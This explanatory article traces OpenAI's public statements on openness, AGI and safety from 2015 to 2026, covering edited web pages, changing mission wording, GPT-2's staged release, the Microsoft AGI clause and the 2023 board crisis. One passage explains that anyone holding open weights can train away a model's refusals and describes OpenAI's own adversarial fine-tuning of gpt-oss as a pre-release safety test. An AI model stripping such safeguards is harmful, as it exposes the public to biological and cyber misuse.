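# What OpenAI's blog and research pages say about openness, AGI and safety, 2015 to 2026

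## What OpenAI publishes and how reliable the pages are as a record

OpenAI is an American company that builds artificial intelligence systems, including the chatbot ChatGPT. Its founders announced it on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges from donors. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and by 2024 Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into it. Ebrahim's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* describes the structure that followed in October 2025, after an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the stock in OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a business that must consider interests beyond those of its shareholders).

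OpenAI has explained itself on its own website since 2015. Anyone who wants to know what it has promised about openness, safety or artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) has to start there and know how reliable the site is as a record.

A saved copy of OpenAI's early mission page, from when the staff numbered 60, has a menu of four items: Research, Systems, About and Blog. In October 2022 OpenAI had a single blog, under /blog, and labelled its posts "Announcements" or "Research". By mid-2025, when Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected its articles for *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, the site had separate News and Research sections. In November 2026 the menu on OpenAI's *Safety* news page divided /news into ten topics, including Company, Product, Global Affairs and "Intelligence Age". The research list has its own page under /research,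 but most articles, whatever their topic, have addresses that begin with /index. Old citations to /blog therefore no longer match the site's layout.

OpenAI now publishes some material on separate sites. Its recent system cards are on a site about deployment safety. Another site is a blog for research on alignment, the work of making an AI system act as its developers and users intend. The first post, *Hello World*, describes the blog as a lab notebook for ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper.

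### Who speaks, and how far the words bind

The 2018 Charter has the broadest scope of anything on the site. It sets out principles that OpenAI says "will guide us" until AGI arrives. It states the position of the whole organisation but gives outsiders no way to enforce it. Ordinary posts with "OpenAI" in the author line also state company positions, usually on narrower matters such as a product or a policy proposal.

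Signed essays are harder to classify as personal or company statements. Altman's name is on OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), but he writes "we" and "our mission" throughout, and OpenAI published it on its site as company news. It can reasonably be read as OpenAI's stated position, though one that depends more than the Charter does on who is chief executive. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared it to an admirable ExxonMobil statement on climate change, with firm commitments for when climate change becomes a real threat. Many such promises are weak because they apply only at some later point, and the company that made them will have a large say in whether that point has come.

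Research papers report results under the names of their authors, who often include people working elsewhere. A finding in a paper is not company policy, even when OpenAI publicises it. A system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that OpenAI publishes with a model, is closer to a factual statement by the company itself. Outsiders can check parts of it because it covers one model at one date. OpenAI also adds to existing cards. On 26 October 2026, for example, it published an addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra to the card for GPT-6 Astra.

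The usage policies set out what customers may do with OpenAI's products. They are the most binding text on the site in the everyday sense, but they bind customers rather than OpenAI, which can change them at any time.

### Pages that changed after publication

OpenAI has rewritten its founding post, *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), as well as its policies. The version on its site keeps the original date and says OpenAI wants AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the full text on the day it came out for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, and in that copy the sentence ends "as is possible safely".

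Other sources support the copy's wording. Durusau (2015), in *Introducing OpenAI*, pasted the whole announcement into his blog shortly before midnight the same day, with the same ending. Journalists also quoted the longer wording in AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015), MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and BBC's *Tech giants pledge $1bn for 'altruistic AI' venture, OpenAI*. One report from 11 December, The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), has the shorter form, but its writer spliced the quotation together from two different paragraphs. The writer may have trimmed the quotation or used a very early second version, so the date of the edit is uncertain. Someone also updated the Twitter handle at the foot of the post and removed an email address. The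 live page doesn't mention any revision or explain the missing word.

In the 2015 version of the post, the founders wanted AI to spread as widely as was safely possible. The current version omits safety and leaves feasibility as the only limit, so anyone who relies on the live page will think the founders put fewer conditions on wide distribution than they did.

Two later edits drew immediate attention, and OpenAI explained both. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policies prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI had removed "military and warfare". The new text prohibited users from harming themselves or others and kept weapons as an example. The Decoder published screenshots of both versions.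 Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, but declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. He added in a second email that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the update gave it "the ability to have these discussions".

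Those are different explanations. Readability would explain a shorter page with the same meaning, but the second email was a concession that the meaning had changed, as the critics had argued. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about military risks, read the new policy as putting legality ahead of safety. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought it left room to support military operations as long as nobody developed weapons, narrowly defined.

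A year later OpenAI revised its Economic Blueprint, a set of proposals for American AI policy. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI revises policy doc to remove reference to "politically unbiased" AI* (2025), which relays a TechCrunch report, the statement that models "should aim to be politically unbiased by default" was in the first draft but not in the draft of 13 January 2025. A spokesperson said that the company had wanted to "streamline" the document and that other texts covered objectivity, including the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. If the Model Spec does cover objectivity, the deletion changed little in OpenAI's overall position, but the Blueprint could no longer be quoted for that statement. On the page that introduces the Blueprint, OpenAI (2025) calls it "a living document" and gives a dated note for a 20 February update about workforce proposals.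 The page has no such note for the January deletion, possibly because it went up on the same day as the revised draft.

OpenAI can also revise its account of the past in a new post without editing the old pages. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, had accused the company of doing this in a safety post that discussed GPT-2, its 2019 language model.

### The mission in the tax filings

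The mission statements in OpenAI's tax returns are much harder to revise quietly than its web pages. The non-profit is a tax-exempt charity, so each year it files a public return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and the form asks for a brief description of its mission. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the text from each return for 2016 to 2024 and shows every edit. Willison points out that the wording has some legal weight, since the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity should keep its exemption.

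In its 2016 tax return, OpenAI said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans and capabilities openly. It removed the sentence about sharing in 2018. In 2021 it changed the goal from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying safe AI itself. The 2022 return introduced the word "safely", in a mission to build AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The return for 2024, which became public in November 2025, drops both the safety language and the clause about financial return. Its one-sentence mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

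Press accounts have slightly confused the sequence. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writes that "safely" was in every earlier filing, but the texts she reproduces include it only for 2022 and 2023. The phrase "safe AI technology" appeared in all the filings from 2016 to 2023. The title is also wrong about the number of changes, since six wordings make five changes.

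Ebrahim noticed the deletion while reviewing the latest return and takes it as an explicit sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. He acknowledges that the company still mentions safety when it discusses its mission online, but thinks it will be hard to hold its boards to account for a goal that is missing from the formal mission. OpenAI's answer, quoted by Gioino, is that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

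The website supports part of that answer. The early mission page spoke of building "safe AGI", but *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023, gives the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, without the word "safely". OpenAI's tax returns still included that word at the time and omitted it only in the return for 2024. The deletion is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI suddenly changed its mind in 2024. Ebrahim's point about accountability still holds, because the tax return was the text with legal weight.

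### Counting the words

Wilfley and colleagues tried to measure the drift of OpenAI's language across the whole site. They gathered 424 web articles from December 2015 to July 2025, stripped out footnotes and acknowledgements, grouped variants such as "safe", "safety" and "safely" under one heading, and counted each group by year. They also read every article that used the word "ethics" or a relative of it, and compared the site with OpenAI's research publications. These are some of their yearly counts for the web articles:

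| Term | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety, safely | 0 | 16 | 121 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| risk | 0 | 0 | 19 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| policy | 0 | 143 | 27 | 11 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |
| alignment | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| ethics | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

The yearly count for "ethics" never exceeds seven. Only 16 of the 424 articles use any form of the word, and the article that uses it most announces a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included it. Of 52 research articles tagged "Ethics & Safety", seven use the word in the text. The tags also change. For example, *Planning for AGI and beyond* was first tagged "Safety & Alignment" and is now tagged only "Safety".

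The rising numbers are raw counts, and a company that publishes more articles will use most words more often, so the rise from 24 to 687 reflects both a change of emphasis and a change of output. Comparing two words within one year avoids this problem. In 2024 OpenAI used the "safe" group about 98 times for every use of "ethics". The figure for 2025 covers about seven months, and part of the 2019 peak for "safety" comes from the name of a piece of software, Safety Gym. In 2017 "policy" was mostly a term from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, and it meant the rule by which the program picks its next action, not government policy. Wilfley and colleagues say this sense dominates the early counts.

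The zero count for "safe" in 2015 has a different cause. The founding post is evidently in the collection, since "benefit humanity" is counted once for that year, and the post originally contained "safely". Wilfley and colleagues most likely collected the page after that word was edited out. A study of the live site includes any unannounced edits made before the pages were collected.

These counts are good evidence for one of Wilfley and colleagues' findings, that on its website OpenAI discusses the dangers of AI as matters of safety and risk and seldom in the vocabulary of academic ethics. The word "ethics" appears in 17.2% of the research publications and 3.8% of the web articles, although papers tend to be longer and so give any word more chances to appear. Wilfley and colleagues also conclude that OpenAI engages in "ethics-washing", the use of ethical talk to help a company's reputation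 in place of a real constraint. The counts don't establish this. Because OpenAI almost never says "ethics", the argument has to be that "safety" and "responsibility" now serve the same purpose. That would be ethics-washing only if the safety talk were hollow, which could be tested by comparing it with what OpenAI built, tested and released. Wilfley and colleagues leave that comparison to future research.

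### Disclosure and conduct

A second group of researchers compared what OpenAI had published with specific promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone who has them run and alter the model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30, or 83.3%. Anthropic scored 80%, Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%.

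A company earned a point in this scheme if the researchers found one of its own documents that satisfied the indicator. They used no leaks, press reports or outside analysis, and they gave credit for a constructive step even where the company's other conduct contradicted it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies therefore control their own scores by deciding what to publish. One of OpenAI's five misses was a programme for detecting insider threats, which it may have had but kept quiet about for security reasons. Another was empowering its trust and safety teams, which required public evidence that such a team had adequate resources or authority. Without that evidence OpenAI scored zero, which doesn't show how much power the team really had. OpenAI's overall 83.3% is a good score for disclosure, but it doesn't show how the company behaved where it published nothing.

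## Openness: publishing research, releasing models and giving access

OpenAI has called itself open in at least four senses. It has published research and released the weights of some models for anyone to download. It has given the public access to products such as ChatGPT, which run on OpenAI's computers. It has also disclosed, to varying degrees, how it builds and tests its models. A company can do any of these without the others, and much of the argument over whether OpenAI has kept its promise of openness depends on which of them it promised.

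### The founding promises

In December 2015 OpenAI's promises of openness were mainly about research. It wrote that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents with the world. Conn's launch-day copy has the same wording, so OpenAI seems not to have changed this passage when it edited the sentence about distributing AI widely. The founders made no promise about releasing model weights, and they encouraged researchers to publish without requiring it.

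On its early mission page, OpenAI promised not to "keep information private for private benefit", but expected in the long term to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. This is the easiest of the early statements to test, because it permits secrecy for safety but not for private benefit. In the 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that it published most of its AI research, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce "traditional publishing" in future and make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. The Charter doesn't repeat the pledge about private benefit.

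The founders had privately discussed becoming less open almost from the start. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, research director Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman about an article on the dangers of open-sourcing AI. The article considered a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes enormously capable in a very short time. If OpenAI open-sourced everything, someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware could use the work to build an unsafe system that underwent a hard takeoff. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

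OpenAI (2024) made this exchange public in a reply to Musk's lawsuit, which described the company as a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft in all but name (Fortune, 2024). The main text of the reply omits the end of Sutskever's sentence, which CMSWire prints. In it, he says that sharing everything is the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concludes that openness was mostly a recruiting tactic. That goes a little beyond the email, in which Sutskever gives recruitment as a reason to share for the time being but doesn't say it is the only one. Still, Sutskever expected a retreat from openness, and Musk accepted it, within a month of an announcement that hadn't mentioned one.

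### GPT-2, February to November 2019

GPT-2, announced on 14 February 2019, was the first major model that OpenAI held back on safety grounds. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes it as a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue coherently for a page or more. About half its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical ones. It also sometimes made mistakes such as writing about fires burning under water.

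OpenAI published a technical paper on GPT-2, the code for generating text and a small version of the model with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset, saying that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It cited the Charter's sentence about publishing less and called the decision an experiment, saying "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI expected other groups to reproduce the model, but believed that withholding it would limit who could do so at first and give researchers time to discuss the implications. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

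In May it adopted what it called staged release, in which it would publish larger and larger versions and study the effects of each. It released a version with 355 million parameters and shared the two larger ones privately with partners. One reason it gave was that many others could already train a model of that size. It also published about 250,000 samples of output from each version for people working on detection. (OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later restated them as 124, 355 and 774 million.)

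OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in August. By then it had four research partners. Cornell University was studying how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon was looking at bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was testing whether detectors still worked after someone had retrained the model. In one Cornell group, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked some of the samples to imitate a real disinformation campaign. OpenAI had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had released a full-sized copy. Two other developers of language models had adopted staged release. But by the end of the month, a recent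 master's graduate, Vanya Cohen, had recreated an open-source version, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

On 5 November, OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model with code and weights (Synced, 2019). Cornell's readers had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the version before that. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. The Middlebury researchers had found a real danger. They could make GPT-2 produce white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist or anarchist propaganda by training it further on material from each ideology. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but in August the company had estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. OpenAI reported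 "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Others had released larger language models since August, so withholding GPT-2 now offered little protection. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model had defenders from the start. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that the main danger was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Investigators had spotted a mass of fake comments to an American regulator because the comments were nearly identical, but GPT-2 could word each one differently at almost no cost. Zelikman conceded that someone would probably publish a copy within months, and that the governments and companies with most to gain from misuse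 could build their own. He still supported withholding the model because the field needed to practise on a case where mistakes would do little harm.

Many academics called OpenAI's claims of danger overblown or disingenuous, and some suspected a publicity stunt, according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. OpenAI had let selected news outlets try a demo of the model it was withholding. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own output, so withholding them slowed down defenders more than imitators. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had itself used a staged release, praised the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

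The accusation of hype applies more to the publicity than to the February post, in which OpenAI described GPT-2's failures and claimed only to be gaining time. It gained about six months, but it is much less clear that the delay prevented any harm. The lack of visible misuse could mean that the delay helped or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second explanation seems more likely, since copies and larger models were in circulation by November.

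### Closed models, open weights and a published loss curve

OpenAI didn't repeat the staged release with its next large language model. The table places GPT-2 and the later cases under the four senses of openness.

| Case | Research published | Weights released | Public access | Building and testing disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Yes | Smallest version only | Download of that version | Mostly, but not training code or dataset |
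| GPT-2, November 2019 | Yes | Yes | Download | Mostly, but only part of the dataset |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Yes | No | Paid service, by application at first | Mostly, in the paper |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Results, not methods | No | Paid products | Tests, but not size, data or training |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | In part | Yes | Download | Design and tests, but not the dataset |
| Loss record, 2026 | One set of measurements | No | No | One measure of progress |

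GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a detailed paper in 2020 but offered the model only through an API, which let customers send text to OpenAI's computers and get the model's output back. It gave three reasons for not releasing the weights: sales would help pay for its research, few outsiders could afford to run so large a model, and an API would let it respond to misuse. An API does have that safety advantage, since OpenAI can cut off an abusive customer but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. But from then on OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to keep weights private, and outsiders could no longer easily tell which lay behind a particular decision.

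OpenAI then began to use access as its main evidence of openness. In its reply to Musk, it pointed to a free version of its technology that hundreds of millions of people used. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote that OpenAI wants "truly general AI" to reach as many people as it can, and contrasted this with a future in which a few companies control superintelligence. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that this omits another alternative, a market with many competing providers. If openness means access for users, OpenAI can remain a central supplier and still present itself as spreading power. Releasing model weights would make users less dependent on OpenAI, because people who have the weights can keep using the models without it.

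With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI also stopped publishing how it had made the model. The technical report gave test results and came with a long account of risks, but left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power, the dataset and the training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. In the Charter, it had predicted that it would publish less because of safety and security, and on its early mission page it had ruled out secrecy for private benefit. OpenAI could answer that a laboratory has to stay at the front of the field to influence it, as it also wrote in the Charter, and that leading costs money. That makes the omission defensible under the Charter as a whole, but it is much harder to reconcile with the mission page.

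In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals, so OpenAI's researchers did this themselves before the release. They trained the larger model to be as capable as they could in biology and cyberattacks, then tested the result. It scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and did not reach the "High" danger level in the company's Preparedness Framework. It had at most a small lead in biology over other developers' open-weight models.

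The Middlebury researchers had tried something similar on GPT-2, but in 2025 the hostile retraining was a condition of release and aimed at much graver harms. The result depends on how well OpenAI's team could bring out dangerous abilities at the time. Someone with better methods may later get more out of the same weights, which OpenAI can no longer withdraw.

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) disclosed how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The measure, called loss or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) note that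 the record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same body of OpenAI's own code. They calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss, therefore fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would help competitors but thought the industry's need for shared safety measures outweighed this. In 2023 OpenAI had given competition as a reason for withholding information. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called the post "great and rare transparency" but said he would still like to see loss plotted against computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also welcomed the post, but pointed out that the measure leaves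 out everything models learn after pretraining, that scores are hard to compare between companies, and that the test set is small.

Outsiders can't rerun the test without OpenAI's private code, and the models' sizes and training methods remain secret. Even so, the disclosure quickly drew a response from Anthropic, whose chief science officer published the company's own curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) remarks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share such data. Sharing it comes close to fulfilling the Charter's promise to share more research relevant to safety and standards.

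### The dispute over what GPT-2 meant

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI gave a new explanation for its caution in 2019. It used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI wrote that this was its approach to GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and tries to make each one safe by learning from the last. Under this policy, which it calls iterative deployment, it releases successive systems to the public and studies how people use them.

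Miles Brundage, the former policy lead, rejected this history. He co-wrote the February 2019 post and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release. According to Nolan, he said that "none of" the caution had rested on a discontinuous view of AGI. In his view, OpenAI was already practising iterative deployment, because it released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

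OpenAI may have softened the passage, however. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version that calls the caution "disproportionate" and says OpenAI "didn't release the model". The current page reads "initially didn't release", which at least allows for the release in November 2019.

The 2019 posts support Brundage's account of the motive. In February, OpenAI said it feared that the model it had just built could be used for fake news, impersonation and spam. It expected such concerns to "grow over time", which suggests a gradual process. The best evidence for the 2025 account is a remark by Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that anyone who builds AGI will need many past examples of handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Practice for AGI was therefore part of the purpose, but practising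 on weak systems makes as much sense if progress is gradual as it does if there is a sudden jump. Sutskever's email shows that in 2016 the founders were thinking about a hard takeoff, but the GPT-2 posts don't connect it to the release.

Staged release and iterative deployment both move in steps, and Brundage is right that the first foreshadowed the second, but his account is a little too neat. OpenAI didn't call the process staged release until May. In February it had promised a public discussion within six months, but not a larger model. The two policies also draw on different evidence. With GPT-2, OpenAI learned a good deal from partners who studied the full model while the public could not have it. Iterative deployment relies more on what happens after the public gets a system.

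Altman's April 2026 account falls between the two. He writes that OpenAI was nervous about releasing the weights because it wasn't sure how they would affect society. Brundage and the 2019 posts give the same motive. In retrospect Altman calls the fear "a misplaced worry", but he credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. The outcome suggests that OpenAI overestimated the danger, but waiting wasn't necessarily a mistake, because in February 2019 nobody had the partner studies or the months of public use that later made release look safe.

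The disagreement matters because it affects how much evidence of danger OpenAI will want before it delays a future model. In public comments that Nolan quotes, Brundage wrote that the 2025 post seemed to treat concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, which he called "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that learning from release works best when each system differs little from the one before, which may not be true of OpenAI's systems. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of human extinction from AI, makes the more basic objection that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, uncertainty is a reason to wait. Altman's principles do include a commitment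 to err on the side of caution under uncertainty and relax constraints as evidence comes in, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

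## AGI: its definition, the promises tied to it and who controls it

Several of OpenAI's strongest promises apply only when AGI is near or has arrived, so when they apply depends on how the company defines the term. In its Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition gives economists something to measure because it ties AGI to the labour market rather than to consciousness or intelligence tests.

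Anyone applying the Charter's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", would first have to decide which work counts. Suppose a system did every desk job better than people but couldn't fit a pipe or lift a patient. It might meet the definition if "most" refers to total wages but not if it refers to the number of jobs. The system could be compared with a typical worker or the best one, with or without counting the cost of running it. The economic value of work also changes, because work that software does for almost nothing soon loses much of its market value. The Charter has no rule on any of this, and it names nobody to announce that AGI has arrived.

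In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI gave a different definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". Its chief scientist later cast more doubt on the idea of a threshold, writing in *An Alien Mind* that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence, and that AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability (Pachocki, 2026). This vagueness is a bigger problem for a contract that depends on AGI than for a mission statement, because the parties need a way to tell when AGI exists.

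### The Microsoft agreement

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) said it would cover its costs by licensing some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, because building a product would change its focus. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a resulting agreement, in force for years, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The agreement gave OpenAI an incentive to declare AGI early and Microsoft an incentive to delay the declaration.

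In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI the year before. According to documents that OpenAI gave investors, it would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, so the figure comes from press reporting. A profit test is easier to apply than the Charter's definition, but it doesn't measure how capable a system is. OpenAI might earn $100 billion from a system that did a narrow range of work very well, while strong competition could keep profits low on a system that outperformed people at nearly everything.

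The terms changed in October 2025. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) said that it would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. However, Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran until 2032 and included models built after AGI. The post doesn't say who would choose the panel or what test it would apply.

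On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI amended their deal again. Microsoft keeps its licence, now non-exclusive, until 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. He is probably right, since the licence and the payments now end on set dates whatever OpenAI builds. This removes this financial reason for OpenAI to call something AGI and for Microsoft to deny it. But the expert panel, the only body outside OpenAI that would have ruled on a declaration of AGI, also appears to have lost its purpose.

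### The stop-and-assist clause

The Charter's unusual promise to help a competitor in some circumstances also depends on AGI. OpenAI made it because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions.

| Part of the clause | The Charter's terms | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The other project | "value-aligned, safety-conscious" | Whose values, and how much evidence of safety is enough |
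| Its progress | It "comes close to building AGI" | What counts as AGI |
| Its position | It gets close "before we do" | What happens if both are close |
| Example of a trigger | "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" | Who estimates the odds, and whether another trigger could replace this one |
| OpenAI's duty | To stop competing and start assisting | The details, which depend on case-by-case agreements |

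Suppose a careful rival had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. That would meet the example trigger, but if OpenAI put its own chances at 70%, it could argue that the rival wouldn't build it first. OpenAI would make both estimates and have an obvious interest in the result. Even so, the clause specifies an action and gives a rough number, which is more than most corporate promises about AGI do. In *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) also warned investors that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid such a race, even if they received nothing.

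The five principles that Altman published in April 2026 don't include the clause. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems "before proceeding further". This is broader than the Charter's promise in some ways, because it includes governments and doesn't require a rival to be ahead. But it is a forecast, and Altman doesn't specify what would trigger this cooperation or commit OpenAI to stop competing.

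Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, treated Altman's post as an update of the 2018 Charter and reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. That goes too far, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's site in June 2026 with the clause about stepping aside intact, and OpenAI had not withdrawn it. Desmarais's case is stronger on emphasis, since OpenAI's public policy agenda that month (OpenAI, 2026) listed Altman's five principles as the guide to its work and didn't mention the Charter. Altman had promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but his post doesn't mention the Charter either, or explain which document prevails where they differ.

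### Control of the company

OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Fortune (2019) noted that many rival laboratories belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and so didn't have to pay market rates for server time. OpenAI called the new entity a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could make at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the non-profit.

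The non-profit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake in it, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost money.

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in its responsibilities. The announcement gave no examples. Four days later OpenAI decided to rehire him. In messages published on his return, Altman and Bret Taylor introduced a new board of Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, with a non-voting observer from Microsoft, and promised an independent review. Of the four directors who remained after Altman's dismissal,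 only D'Angelo kept his seat, while Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board.

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review for a committee of Taylor and Summers. It interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had stated its reasons accurately. The board had removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It concluded that they had been within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

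This conclusion doesn't fully clear Altman, because a board can dismiss a chief executive it doesn't trust even if nothing obliges it to, and the summary doesn't describe what Altman had told the directors or kept from them. The episode also exposed a weakness in the 2019 structure. The non-profit's directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but after they used it, he returned within days and most of them left.

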